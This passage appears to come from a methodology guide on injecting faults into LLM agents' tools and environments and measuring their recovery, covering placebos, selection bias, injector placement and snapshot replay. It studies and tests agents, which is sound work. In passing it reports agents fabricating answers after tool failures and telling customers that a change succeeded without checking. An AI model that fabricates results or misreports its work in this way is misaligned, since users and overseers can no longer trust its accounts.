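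6. **Fix the levels and start again with new runs.** As with the choice of injection point, the runs used for the selection would bias the result.

Very small pilots can be misleading. If an agent survives a fault in all 10 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). If it survives all 20 runs of a larger pilot, the limit is 14%.

Agents are usually easiest to tell apart when the fault is severe enough that they recover about half the time. If the log-odds of recovery, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, rise linearly with an agent's skill, a small difference in skill changes the recovery rate $r$ in proportion to $r(1-r)$. The random error in the measured rate is proportional to $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, so the number of runs needed to detect the difference is proportional to $\frac{1}{r(1-r)}$. An experimenter needs about five times as many runs at a recovery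 rate of 95% as at 50%.

All agents should face the same severity levels. Tuning the fault until each agent recovers half the time would erase the difference between agents the experiment is meant to measure. If one level is too easy for the strongest agent and the next is too hard for the weakest, the experimenter can run every agent at both and report the results for each level separately.

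## Checking that the fault took effect and could be overcome

Even a well-chosen fault may never reach the agent. In the sales task, for example, an agent may add up the amounts with a shell command and never call the broken file reader. Before trusting a recovery rate, an experimenter has to check that the fault fired and changed what the agent received. The experimenter also has to check that the agent could still finish the task and find evidence of the fault, and that the injection mechanism caused no other problems.

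### Did the fault fire and change anything?

According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the agent never made the targeted call in 118 of RetryRealistic's 2,100 faulted runs, so the fault didn't fire. The fault that returns partial data fired 307 times but changed nothing in 84 of those cases, because the targeted call had returned a single row, an error, or a web response with no numbers to rescale.

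| Partial-data fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| Assigned | 324 |
| Fired | 307 |
| Changed the result | 223 |

The fault affected 223 of the 324 runs, and we can call the other 101 inert. The published fabrication rate for this fault, 38.3%, covers all 324 runs and corresponds to about 124 fabricated answers. If all of those came from affected runs, the rate among affected runs would be 56%.

An experimenter can prevent many faults from firing without effect by applying the alteration to each task's true result beforehand and confirming that the output differs. For example, a fault that drops half the rows of a table needs a table with at least two rows. Similarly, *When Agentic Executions Fail* redirects a call only to a tool that behaves differently from the intended one. Before collecting data, Kraishan runs a self-test on every task to confirm that clean runs contain no injected fault, that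 each fault fires exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that a corrupted value differs from the original but has the same type.

During the experiment, *When Agentic Executions Fail* keeps its injection log separate from the trace given to its fault detector. In a recovery experiment, the agent must also have no access to the log or to any label that marks a response as artificial.

Even when a fault changes a tool's result, the agent may not need that result to complete the task. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* placed a fault injector between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. In one of its 450 faulted runs, the tools denied access to an agent looking for upcoming AI conferences. The agent still scored 9.4 out of 10 for completing the task, but only because it hardly needed the tools and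 could answer from the model's general knowledge.

The logs also show which types of fault occurred often enough to study. That injector chose among permanent, intermittent and transient faults. Intermittent and transient faults together made up almost 9% of the selection weights but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired, far too few to show how agents handle them.

### What inert runs do to the estimate

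Inert runs dilute the measured effect. Let $a$ be the share of faulted runs that the fault affected, and $d$ the average drop in success among those runs. If inert runs succeed as often as they would have without the injection, then

$$p_c-p_f=a\,d$$

where $p_c$ and $p_f$ are the success rates of all clean and all faulted runs. For the partial-data fault, 27% of firings were inert, so $a\approx 0.73$. An observed drop of 20 points would then correspond to $20/0.73\approx 27.5$ points among the affected runs. Including the 17 runs in which the fault never fired lowers $a$ to 0.69 and raises the result to about 29 points.

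It is tempting to discard the inert runs and compare the rest with all the clean runs. But the agent's own behavior helps to decide which runs are inert, so the remaining runs may differ from the clean ones in more than the fault. Suppose that half the runs of the sales task count the rows as a check, that these runs are more careful in general, and that the fault makes the row count wrong:

| Runs | Clean success | Faulted success |
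|---|---|---|
| 50 that count the rows | 95% | 75% |
| 50 that don't | 55% | 55% |
| All 100 | 75% | 65% |

If the experimenter discards the inert runs from the faulted group only, 75% of the remaining faulted runs succeed, the same as in the clean group. The fault then seems harmless, although it lowered the careful runs' success rate by 20 points. Keeping all the runs and dividing the 10-point drop by 0.5 gives the correct figure of 20 points.

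Alternatively, the experimenter can apply the same rule to both groups. In the clean runs, the injector records where the fault would have fired and whether it would have changed the result, but delivers the true result. In this example, the rule would select the clean runs that count the rows, and the experimenter would compare 95% with 75%. This works because both groups face identical conditions until the fault fires, so the fault can't influence which runs get that far. It doesn't work for damage that exists from the start. For example, an agent that lists a folder and sees that it has no permission to read a file may never try to open it.

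Studies differ in how they handle inert runs. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,536 faulted runs because the fault never fired, and acknowledges that in the remaining runs the agent's own choices led it to the fault. The missing-tool fault fired in only 273 of 384 runs, and agents recovered in 39.9% of those. Over all 384 runs, the recovery rate would be 28% if none of the excluded runs had ended in the same state as its clean reference, and 57% if all of them had. The comparison with clean runs therefore depends partly on the exclusion.

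*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* paired each run meant to receive a fault with a clean run that used the same task, model and agent framework. Its main analysis kept all 450 runs meant to receive a fault, including 55 that did not receive one. The average score fell by 60%, or by 67% excluding those 55 runs and their clean partners. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) also paired each run containing an injected wrong argument with a clean run of the same task.

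Pairing doesn't fully remove the bias, because the clean partner may have behaved differently. The 55 runs averaged 6.93 points out of 10 and their clean partners averaged 7.61, although no fault had reached either group. The agent made no tool calls in 29 of the 55, which may have lowered their scores. The paper rightly warns against treating these runs as a randomized control group.

### Could the agent still finish the task?

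If a fault makes the task impossible, a failure says nothing about the agent's ability to recover. The experimenter can check this with three short scripts, which for an altered read in the sales task should give these results:

| Script | Clean task | Faulted task |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Adds up the first result it receives | Passes | Fails |
| Also counts the rows and recovers any that are missing | Passes | Passes |

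If the first script passes, the grader is too lenient. If the second passes despite the fault, the fault doesn't affect the grade. If the third passes using only the agent's tools and permissions, and within the step limit, a correct outcome is possible.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, apply the first and last of these ideas to tasks without injected faults. In their tasks, agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before running any paid models, they generated 720 tasks and confirmed that a solver with access to the expected result passed every one, while a program that did nothing failed every one. For a fault-injection experiment, the solver has to run again with the fault active, because the fault may block the steps it normally takes.

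Designing an alternative route into a task doesn't guarantee that agents can overcome the fault. Every RetryRealistic task has such a route, yet agents seldom gave a correct answer after a permission error. The agents may have overlooked the intended route, or the fault may have made that route harder to use than the designers expected. Running a script that follows the route while the permission is missing would help distinguish these explanations.

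General rules about what a fault may touch also help. OSWorld-Noisy, for example, bans faults that disturb files the grader uses. If the experimenter deliberately makes a task impossible, the grader should accept an honest report of the problem, and the results should appear separately from those of solvable tasks.

### Did evidence of the fault arrive in time?

An agent can only correct a silent fault if something reveals it. He and colleagues examine this requirement in SSCBench, published in October 2026. It contains 1,191 faulted runs by five agent configurations, each with a different model, in simulated airline and retail customer service. It uses four fault operators, which are rules for creating a fault:

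| Operator | False information | What can contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | An earlier return date for a trip | The outbound flight in the same tool result |
| PaySource | The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same tool result |
| ItemOption | The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
| WriteEffect | A message that a reservation has changed, when it hasn't | A new read of the reservation |

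An observation counts as valid counterevidence only if it meets the five conditions set out earlier. For example, the injection must not have altered it to agree with the falsehood.

The timing matters as well. Let $T_E$ be the step by which all the necessary counterevidence is in the transcript, and $T_S$ the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact after the fault. A use is any message or action that depends on the fact, whether the agent gets it right or wrong. Merely looking the fact up doesn't count. There are three possibilities:

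- $T_E<T_S$: the evidence arrives before the first use.
- $T_S<T_E<\infty$: it arrives only afterwards.
- $T_E=\infty$: it never arrives during the run.

Suppose a tool falsely reports that it has changed a customer's flight. An agent that then reads the reservation and still tells the customer the change succeeded has disregarded evidence, while one that reads the reservation only after telling the customer has spoken without checking.

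For each of their 120 test cases, He and colleagues recorded at least one legitimate way to continue from the fault and obtain evidence against the injected falsehood before its first use. They demonstrated this with the fault active, because a clean run doesn't contain the falsehood and so can't show whether the evidence contradicts it. The continuation doesn't have to finish the task, so it proves that the agent could discover the truth but not that the task was solvable.

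The fault took effect in 1,189 of the 1,191 runs. For the main analysis, He and colleagues used only the first repetition of each case. Their counts for WriteEffect, where the agent has to look for the evidence itself, were as follows:

| Counterevidence | Runs | Runs in which the agent relied on the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
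| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the fault, meaning that they relied on the false message, in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In the 57 runs with contrary evidence before the first use, the rate was 30%, which is a better measure of how often agents ignore such evidence. The 30% mostly reflects two models, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced 54 of those 57 runs.

The 27 runs with late counterevidence show that the false message misled the agent, and that the agent acted without checking first, although it could have. They can't show that the agent disregarded counterevidence, because none was in its transcript when it first relied on the message.

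By the end of these runs, the agent no longer endorsed the false message in 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, but it still endorsed it in 14 of the 17 with early evidence. Even after the agent stops endorsing the message, the customer's flight stays the same until the agent submits the change again, so He and colleagues recommend reporting prevention, revision and repair separately.

The agents chose when to look for evidence, and those that check early may be more careful in other ways, so the difference between 30% and 100% doesn't measure how much early evidence helps. He and colleagues also removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Runs with evidence before the first use fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and runs that adopted the fault rose from 76 to 115. The cue therefore mattered, though it may have affected more than the timing of the evidence.

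The timing has to come from each run's transcript, because repeated runs of the same case by the same model sometimes fell into different groups. Language models are unreliable at identifying this timing. Even with a description of the particular fault, one model found the exact step where the agent first relied on the falsehood in only 49% of the runs where the agent had relied on it. The model also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 20 other faulted runs for which it gave a verdict. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample.

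### The placebo in ReplayRCA

Restarting a run can change its outcome even if nobody injects a fault. Canale and Soulis measure this effect in ReplayRCA, also from October 2026. They study the reverse of fault injection, in which a model reads another agent's failed run and tries to rescue it by replacing one action:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before the chosen step.
2. Execute the replacement action and let the original agent continue. Do this five times.
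3. Restore the same state, execute the agent's original action instead, and let it continue. Do this five times as well.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Step 3 is the placebo. It restores and restarts the run in the same way, giving the agent the same new chance to succeed, but corrects nothing. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at random steps of 62 failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a model that proposed useless corrections at those steps would have received credit for all those successes.

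The placebo has to use the same step as the intervention because the original action's success rate can vary between steps. In one failed run, the original action led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Across the 13 models, correcting for the placebo lowered scores by only about 2 to 12 points, much less than 27.7, so the models evidently tended to choose steps from which the agent rarely recovered by itself. Five continuations per step are too few for a firm conclusion about any single run, but averaging over 62 runs reduces the random error.

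A fault-injection experiment usually starts from a successful run, and the placebo replays that run's original, correct action. If 80% of the placebo continuations and 55% of the faulted ones succeed, the fault lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points. Comparing the faulted continuations with the single recorded success would overstate the drop as 45 points.

An injector that runs continuously needs a different placebo. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compared agents connected directly to their tools with agents whose calls passed through the injector unchanged. None of the 18 score comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. One combination of model and framework scored 0.27 to 0.45 points lower out of 10 with the injector, so the injector may have a small effect. That effect could hardly explain the 4.85-point drop under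 faults, which the paper measured against baseline runs that also had the injector in place.

A placebo that passes results through unchanged doesn't test the code that alters them. For the sales task, a stricter placebo would split the file into rows and reassemble all four, as the faulty version does with three. If reassembly changes the number format or column order, the agent in the faulty run may react to that change instead of the missing row.

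### Testing only tasks that the agent solves cleanly

He and colleagues test a model on a faulted case only after it has solved the clean version. This makes failures easier to interpret, because an agent that can't add up the sales figures will fail with or without a fault. The rule uses only clean runs, so unlike Who&When Pro's filter, it doesn't select faulted runs by their outcome.

But each agent then gets a different set of tasks. For ItemOption, each model qualified for 18 to 22 of the 30 cases. Suppose two agents both recover from 80% of faults in easy tasks and 40% in hard ones. If one solves 50 easy and 50 hard tasks cleanly and the other solves only the 50 easy ones, their recovery rates are 60% and 80%, so the less capable agent looks more robust. Comparing them only on tasks that both solve removes this bias but leaves out the hard tasks. He and colleagues repeated their analysis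 on shared cases and found that the models still differed in when they obtained counterevidence.

A single clean success can also be luck. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, with mean $\bar p$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across tasks, the expected clean success rate on the tasks it passes once is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\bar p+\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar p}$$

For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of another 50. On average, 45 of the first group and 15 of the second pass the filter. If the agent attempts those 60 tasks again without a fault, it solves 75% of them on average. An experimenter who assumed a baseline of 100% would attribute a 25-point loss to a harmless fault.

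Requiring three clean successes in a row would raise the expected rate to 88%, but only about 38 tasks would remain. Whatever the threshold, the baseline should come from new clean runs. Selecting for failures causes the opposite error, understating how often the agent succeeds. Canale and Soulis found three tasks that a relatively strong agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, but when they replayed the failed runs from an early step, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

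### Checklist

1. Apply the alteration to every task's true result before the experiment, and replace tasks where it changes nothing.
2. With the fault active, confirm that a careful script passes and that a script which trusts the false result fails.
3. Log the real and the delivered result of every firing where the agent can't read them.
4. Report how many runs were assigned the fault, how many met it and in how many it changed something. Keep all of them in the main comparison.
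5. When analyzing affected runs separately, select the clean runs by the same rule.
6. For silent faults, record whether counterevidence appeared before the first use, after it or never.
7. Run a placebo with the same machinery at the same point.
8. After selecting tasks by clean success, collect new clean runs and compare agents on the tasks they share.

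## Making injections reproducible

Repeating an injection can mean reproducing the fault, the state in which the agent encounters it, or what the agent does next. An experiment can reproduce one without the others. For example, a harness can drop the same row of the sales file in every run while a hosted model responds differently each time.

### What has to be the same

The requirements depend on the claim:

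| Claim | Fault | State | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents faced the same test | Same | Same at the start of the task | May differ |
| The fault lowers success from this point by 20 points | Same | Same at the injection point | Same probabilities |
| Without the fault, this particular run would have succeeded | Same | Same at the injection point | Exactly the same until the fault |

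The last claim also requires the clean and faulted continuations to share any later randomness, such as random tool failures. Otherwise, a different outcome may be due to luck.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents by returning them to intermediate steps and trying other actions. They define a restored state precisely. Let $\sigma$ save a state and $\rho$ restore it. An environment is forkable for $h$ steps if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions has the same distribution of results from $\rho(\sigma(s_t))$ as from the original state $s_t$. In an environment without randomness, the results must be identical. Because the actions are fixed, an experimenter can test an environment with a script instead of a model.

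Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish the result of such a test as a "replay certificate", which records how often restored runs agree with a reference run. They found several methods that restart agents partway through a run, but found no report of this figure for any of them.

### Where to put the injector

The simplest injector is a wrapper around the agent's tool functions, such as the one agentchaos-tools provides for a popular OpenAI library. The experimenter names a tool, a type of fault and a rate, such as an error on half of all web searches, and attaches the wrapper in the agent's code. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also covers model calls and messages between agents. It can select a fault based on the phase of work or the acting agent, and marks the affected call in the trace. A wrapper can't affect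 actions that bypass the wrapped functions, such as counting rows with a shell command.

A proxy between the agent and its tools usually leaves the agent's code unchanged. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built one for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. It compares up to three runs:

1. In the clean run, the tools really execute, and the proxy saves each response under the tool's name, its arguments and the number of the call.
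2. In the faulted run, the proxy returns the saved responses but alters one of them, which the experimenter selects by tool and call number.
3. In an optional further run, the agent has a remedy, such as automatic retries, and meets the same fault again.

If the agent departs from its earlier calls, the proxy passes the new calls to the live tools, which may return newer data or data that the clean run has changed. In the sales task, the clean run has already written 400 to the report, so an agent that checks the report during the faulted run could find the correct total there. Resetting the environment between runs prevents this. Because the clean run performs real writes, Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons only for read-only or isolated servers.

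Selecting a fault by call number also affects whether it persists across retries. With automatic retries, Llama-3.3-70B passed all 10 timeout scenarios and all 10 permission-error scenarios, up from 3 of each. A real permission error wouldn't normally clear on a second attempt. The injected one probably does because the retry has a new call number, so the proxy no longer alters the response.

Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same saved responses and got identical verdicts. This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. The true disagreement rate could still be as high as 8% (the one-sided 95% limit), and agents can reach the same verdict by different steps.

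The proxy in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* reads each call, determines whether to apply a fault, forwards the call and possibly alters the response, then writes a log entry. For timing faults, it can act before forwarding the call or not forward it at all. Neither the agent nor the tool servers need changes. Such a proxy does not cover tools built directly into the harness or problems with the model's own replies.

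An injector between the agent and the model's interface can alter the model's replies. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* does this by modifying the HTTP client, which sends web requests, while the agent is running, so it runs inside the agent's process and isn't strictly a proxy. AgentBreak is a separate program, and the experimenter only changes the address the agent sends its requests to. A separate program can also serve agents written in other programming languages.

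AgentChaos needs one command before the agent's code to start the injection and one after it to stop. It offers $6\times2\times4+8+9=65$ configurations. Of these, 48 apply one of six fault types to either the text of a reply or its tool call, on one of four schedules: once, every time, at random with a probability of 0.3, or in the first three matching replies. The other 17 either combine faults or test different positions.

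Changing a tool call in a reply is a convenient way to insert a wrong step. If the model asks to write 400 and the injector changes this to 350, the harness writes 350, and the next request presents the altered call as the model's own. Changing a tool result from this position is harder, because the harness resends the whole transcript with every request. The injector has to repeat the change each time, or the original result will reappear. This is why the notes that Woo and colleagues add to a transcript last for only one request.

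Experimenters also need to check whether an injected error arrives as a status code or only as text. In the sample trace for AgentChaos, a message about an HTTP 500 error replaces the model's text, but the trace doesn't show a changed status code. If the agent's program receives the message in an otherwise normal reply, its automatic retries may not start. The evaluation also provides little evidence that existing agents work with AgentChaos without changes, because IntelligentDDS rebuilt the tested systems on a single framework.

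The experimenter has the most control over a simulated environment. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides 6,800 tasks with simulated databases, searches, files and calendars. Each task contains its starting state, success criteria, limits on steps and retries, and a fault plan. A fault can depend on the tool, the call number, a pattern in the arguments, or a random draw with a task-specific seed. An agent connects through two functions, one that resets the task and one that carries out an action. Checksums let other researchers confirm they have the same files.

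The environment repeats exactly if it receives the same actions, but a language model may choose different actions from one run to the next. Sigdel and Baral tested only three rule-based programs, which avoid this problem. Each solved 25% of the tasks, but none of those with a rate limit or an authorization fault, so repeating those faults exactly couldn't distinguish the programs. Sigdel and Baral caution that the simulations don't cover the full range of real tools or the variable delays of real networks.

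| Position | What it can alter | Change to the agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around tool functions | Arguments, results, delays and errors | Usually a few lines of code | Actions that bypass the wrapped functions |
| Proxy before the tools | Tool calls and their results | A new tool address | Built-in tools and the model's replies |
| Injector before the model | Replies, including tool calls, and, with more work, the transcript | A new model address or a modified HTTP client | Faults inside tools and files |
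| Simulated environment | Tools, data and state | A connection to the simulator | Behavior of real services that nobody simulated |

### Snapshots and prefix replay

To inject a fault at step 20 in 50 runs, an experimenter needs 50 copies of the transcript and environment as they were at that step. The transcript is easy to copy. The experimenter can recreate the environment by restoring a snapshot or re-executing the recorded actions. Neither method requires new model calls for the first 20 steps.

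If each recorded action takes $a$ seconds, rebuilding the state at step $t$ for $K$ continuations by prefix replay takes $Kta$ seconds. Snapshots take $w+Kr$ seconds, where $w$ is the time to save the state and $r$ the time to restore it. For 50 continuations from step 20, with three seconds per action, replay takes 50 minutes. If saving and restoring take five seconds each, snapshots take just over four minutes. Replay may be faster for an early step, or for an environment with a very large disk and few actions.

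The overhead of restoring, replaying and continuing runs can determine whether a method is worthwhile. In Li and colleagues' training method, alternative continuations used 133 of 321 GPU hours. In a smaller test, the method outperformed ordinary training at the actual overhead of restoring and replaying and at twice that overhead, but not at four times.

| | Snapshot | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|
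| Time to rebuild a later step | Depends on the size of the state | Grows with the number of steps |
| Running programs | Restored only if the snapshot includes their memory | Rebuilt if every action has the same effect again |
| Outside services | Not called again, but their data stay as they are | Called again, unless saved responses replace them |
| Typical hidden error | The snapshot omits part of the state | An action has a different effect the second time |

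Outside services are difficult for both methods. If the first 20 steps include a payment, replaying them makes the payment again. Restoring a snapshot avoids a second payment but can't undo the first, and all fifty continuations may share the same account. Login tokens in the snapshot may also have expired. The experimenter can give each run a new test account or simulate the payment service inside the environment, so that the snapshot includes its records. Saved responses work for services that only return information, as long as the agent doesn't need anything new from them. The environment's clock should also show the same time in every copy.

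A restore can fail without an error message. AppWorld keeps database connections in memory, and when Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied back its database files, the restored files had no effect on the running program. They noticed only because they compared a hash of the restored databases with the expected hash. When they reset the connections first, all 25 restored copies matched.

Prefix replay needs a similar check on the state it produces. *Toward Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 590 points in AppWorld runs by replay. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the paper's check hashed the task, the step and the recorded actions, but not the resulting state. Two runs that execute the same actions always pass this check, even if an action had different effects in the two runs.

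### The missing random-number position

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's measurement shows how a state can pass a more careful check and still be incomplete. They used the grid-filling tasks of AgentCE-Bench, for which they wrote their own snapshot software. A fixed script that had the correct entries chose every action in place of a model, retrying a failed call up to ten times in total per entry.

They first turned off random tool failures, restored five copies of each snapshot and compared their hashes. The copies matched in all 108 states tested. The check also detected all 45 deliberate changes to single fields. But a hash covers only what the snapshot contains, so the check couldn't reveal whether the snapshot had left anything out.

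They then made tool calls fail at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in another. The next number in a sequence set by the random seed determined whether each call failed. The snapshots contained the grid and the transcript but not the position in this sequence.

Suppose the random sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.74, 0.03, 0.55, and a call fails if its number is below 0.05. The experimenter takes a snapshot after two calls. The live run continues with 0.74 and then 0.03, so its second call after the snapshot fails. A copy restored into a new process has the same files and seed but starts again at 0.62, so its fourth call after the snapshot fails instead.

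Across 24 states, each with its own seed, the results were as follows:

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failures | States that differed, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run with the same seed vs. live run | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix replay vs. live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot vs. live run | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies vs. one another | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot with the random-number position vs. live run | 0 | 0 |
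| Final grades in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the copies with one another missed the problem because every copy restarted at the same wrong position, so they all had the same failures, which differed from those in the live run. The copies have to be compared with the live run or a separate prefix replay, because neither is affected by an error that all the snapshots share.

The restored copies matched the live run about as rarely as if their failures had been unrelated. If calls fail at rate $\lambda$, the probability that two independent sequences of failures differ somewhere in $n$ calls is

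$$1-\big(1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\big)^n$$

For five calls, this is 39% at a 5% failure rate and 85% at a 20% failure rate. For the actual run lengths, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated 45% and 84%. The observed shares were 38% and 83%.

An experimenter who looked only at the final grades would have missed the problem with the snapshots, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked. It filled in the grid correctly whether the second call failed or the fourth. A language model might respond differently to a failure at another point, but this measurement included no model, so it doesn't show how much the error would matter in practice.

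Saving the position with the snapshot and restoring it before each continuation removed every divergence. The snapshots may still omit something that matters. For instance, the benchmark's normal runner lets concurrent tasks share one sequence of random numbers, so the timing of one task could change the failures in another. Running each task in its own process avoids this.

Restoring the random number generator's position also gives every continuation the same future random numbers, which helps when comparing a clean continuation with a faulted one. Averaging over many patterns of tool failure, however, requires a new seed for each pair of continuations.

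An extra tool call in one continuation still shifts all its later random numbers. To prevent this, the harness can calculate each number separately from the seed, the tool's name and how many times that tool has been called. An extra call to one tool then doesn't change the numbers for other tools. The snapshot still has to contain the call counts.

### Why models vary on identical input

A model can produce different output even after its environment is restored, because it usually chooses each token at random, with probabilities calculated from the transcript. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, so the model should always choose the most probable token, but in practice its output can still change.

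Rounding is one reason that repeated runs can differ. A computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. Models perform many such additions, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a provider processes together. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The model may then choose a different token and continue from it, which can lead an agent to take a different action.

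A provider may also update a model under the same name, move requests to other hardware or ignore the requested seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed at a temperature of 1, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a model server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the hosted service caused the differences.

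They obtained so few pairs because the agent's runs soon diverged. In the repeated runs, 52 of the 56 calls had a different input than in the original run. Resending saved requests one at a time is therefore a better way to measure a model's repeatability than rerunning the whole task.

A deterministic local engine returns the same tokens whenever it receives the same request. Woo and colleagues used one in their study of error messages, so when the next action differed between two versions of a transcript, the change in the transcript had to be the cause. Other researchers can also check every output. However, a deterministic engine doesn't show how the model behaves when it chooses tokens at random, as most deployed agents do. It also gives only one response per transcript, and a trivial change in wording might have produced another. The experimenter still needs many tasks to show that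 an effect is general.

### When repeated runs are enough

Most recovery experiments estimate how often something happens, so they do not need exact repetition. Repeated runs with confidence intervals are enough if the fault and the restored state are correct. Single runs of a whole benchmark are fairly noisy. Woo and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs.

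Rubey and colleagues show what such an experiment can involve. They ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one, for a total of 6,814 runs. If half the runs of a task succeed, 10 clean and 20 faulted runs give a standard error for the difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{10}+\frac{0.25}{20}}\approx 19\text{ points}$$

That is too imprecise for a conclusion about a single task. Averaging over 218 tasks shrinks it to about 1.3 points, but this figure describes the effect on those tasks only. To generalize to similar tasks, the experimenter should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

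Results without intervals are easy to overinterpret. The project page of AgentChaos claims that four agent systems rank in the same order of robustness with all four language models tested. In its own figures for one programming benchmark, MapCoder always loses the most, but the order of the other three systems changes. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than AutoGen and MAD with GPT-5.2. Some of these differences are only one or two points and may be noise, but a reader can't tell without intervals.

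Li and colleagues point out that averaging several continuations leaves any systematic error in the replay unchanged. If a snapshot omits an open file that the agent needs, every run restored from it starts in the wrong state, and adding runs only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in that state.

Testing the restore with a model would also be expensive. To show that success from a restored state is within 5 points of success from a reference state, an experimenter could aim for a 95% interval of ±5 points on the difference. With success rates near 50%, that requires about 770 runs in each group. A script that repeats fixed actions can find many errors with one comparison per state and no model calls. It makes sense to run this test first, then use unaltered continuations as a control, much like the placebo in ReplayRCA.

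### A sample injection record

The record of an injection should let someone else deliver the same fault and judge how closely the rest of the run can be repeated. It should include software versions, which can change results unexpectedly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran a published analysis with an unsupported version of Python, two of six tables no longer matched byte for byte, although the differences were negligible. All six matched when they used a supported version.

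The injection log is also part of the record. AgentChaos, for example, saves the model's original reply, the altered reply and a marker that shows whether the fault applied. For the altered read in the sales task, a complete record could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task version | Sales total 1.3, with hashes of the task files and the grader |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, provider, date, temperature 0.7, output limit of 4,000 tokens |
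| Harness | Version 2.1, Python 3.12, hash of the instructions, automatic retries off |
| Injector | Version 1.0, wrapper around the file reader |
| Trigger | First read of the sales file, which occurred at step 3 |
| Real payload | 120, 80, 150, 50 |
| Delivered payload | 120, 80, 150 |
| Persistence | Every later read with the same tool; other tools return the truth |
| Seeds | Environment 4101, with the random-number position after two draws; model 17, not guaranteed by the provider |
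| State hash | Hash of files, databases and process state just before the injection, with a list of what it covers |
| Delivered faults in this run | Two of two matching reads altered |
| Delivered faults in the experiment | Assigned to 40 runs, fired in 38, changed the result in 38 |
| Measured replay agreement | 24 of 24 restored states matched a separate prefix replay in every call and final state, using a fixed script |
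| Measured model repeatability | 3 of 20 resent requests returned identical text |
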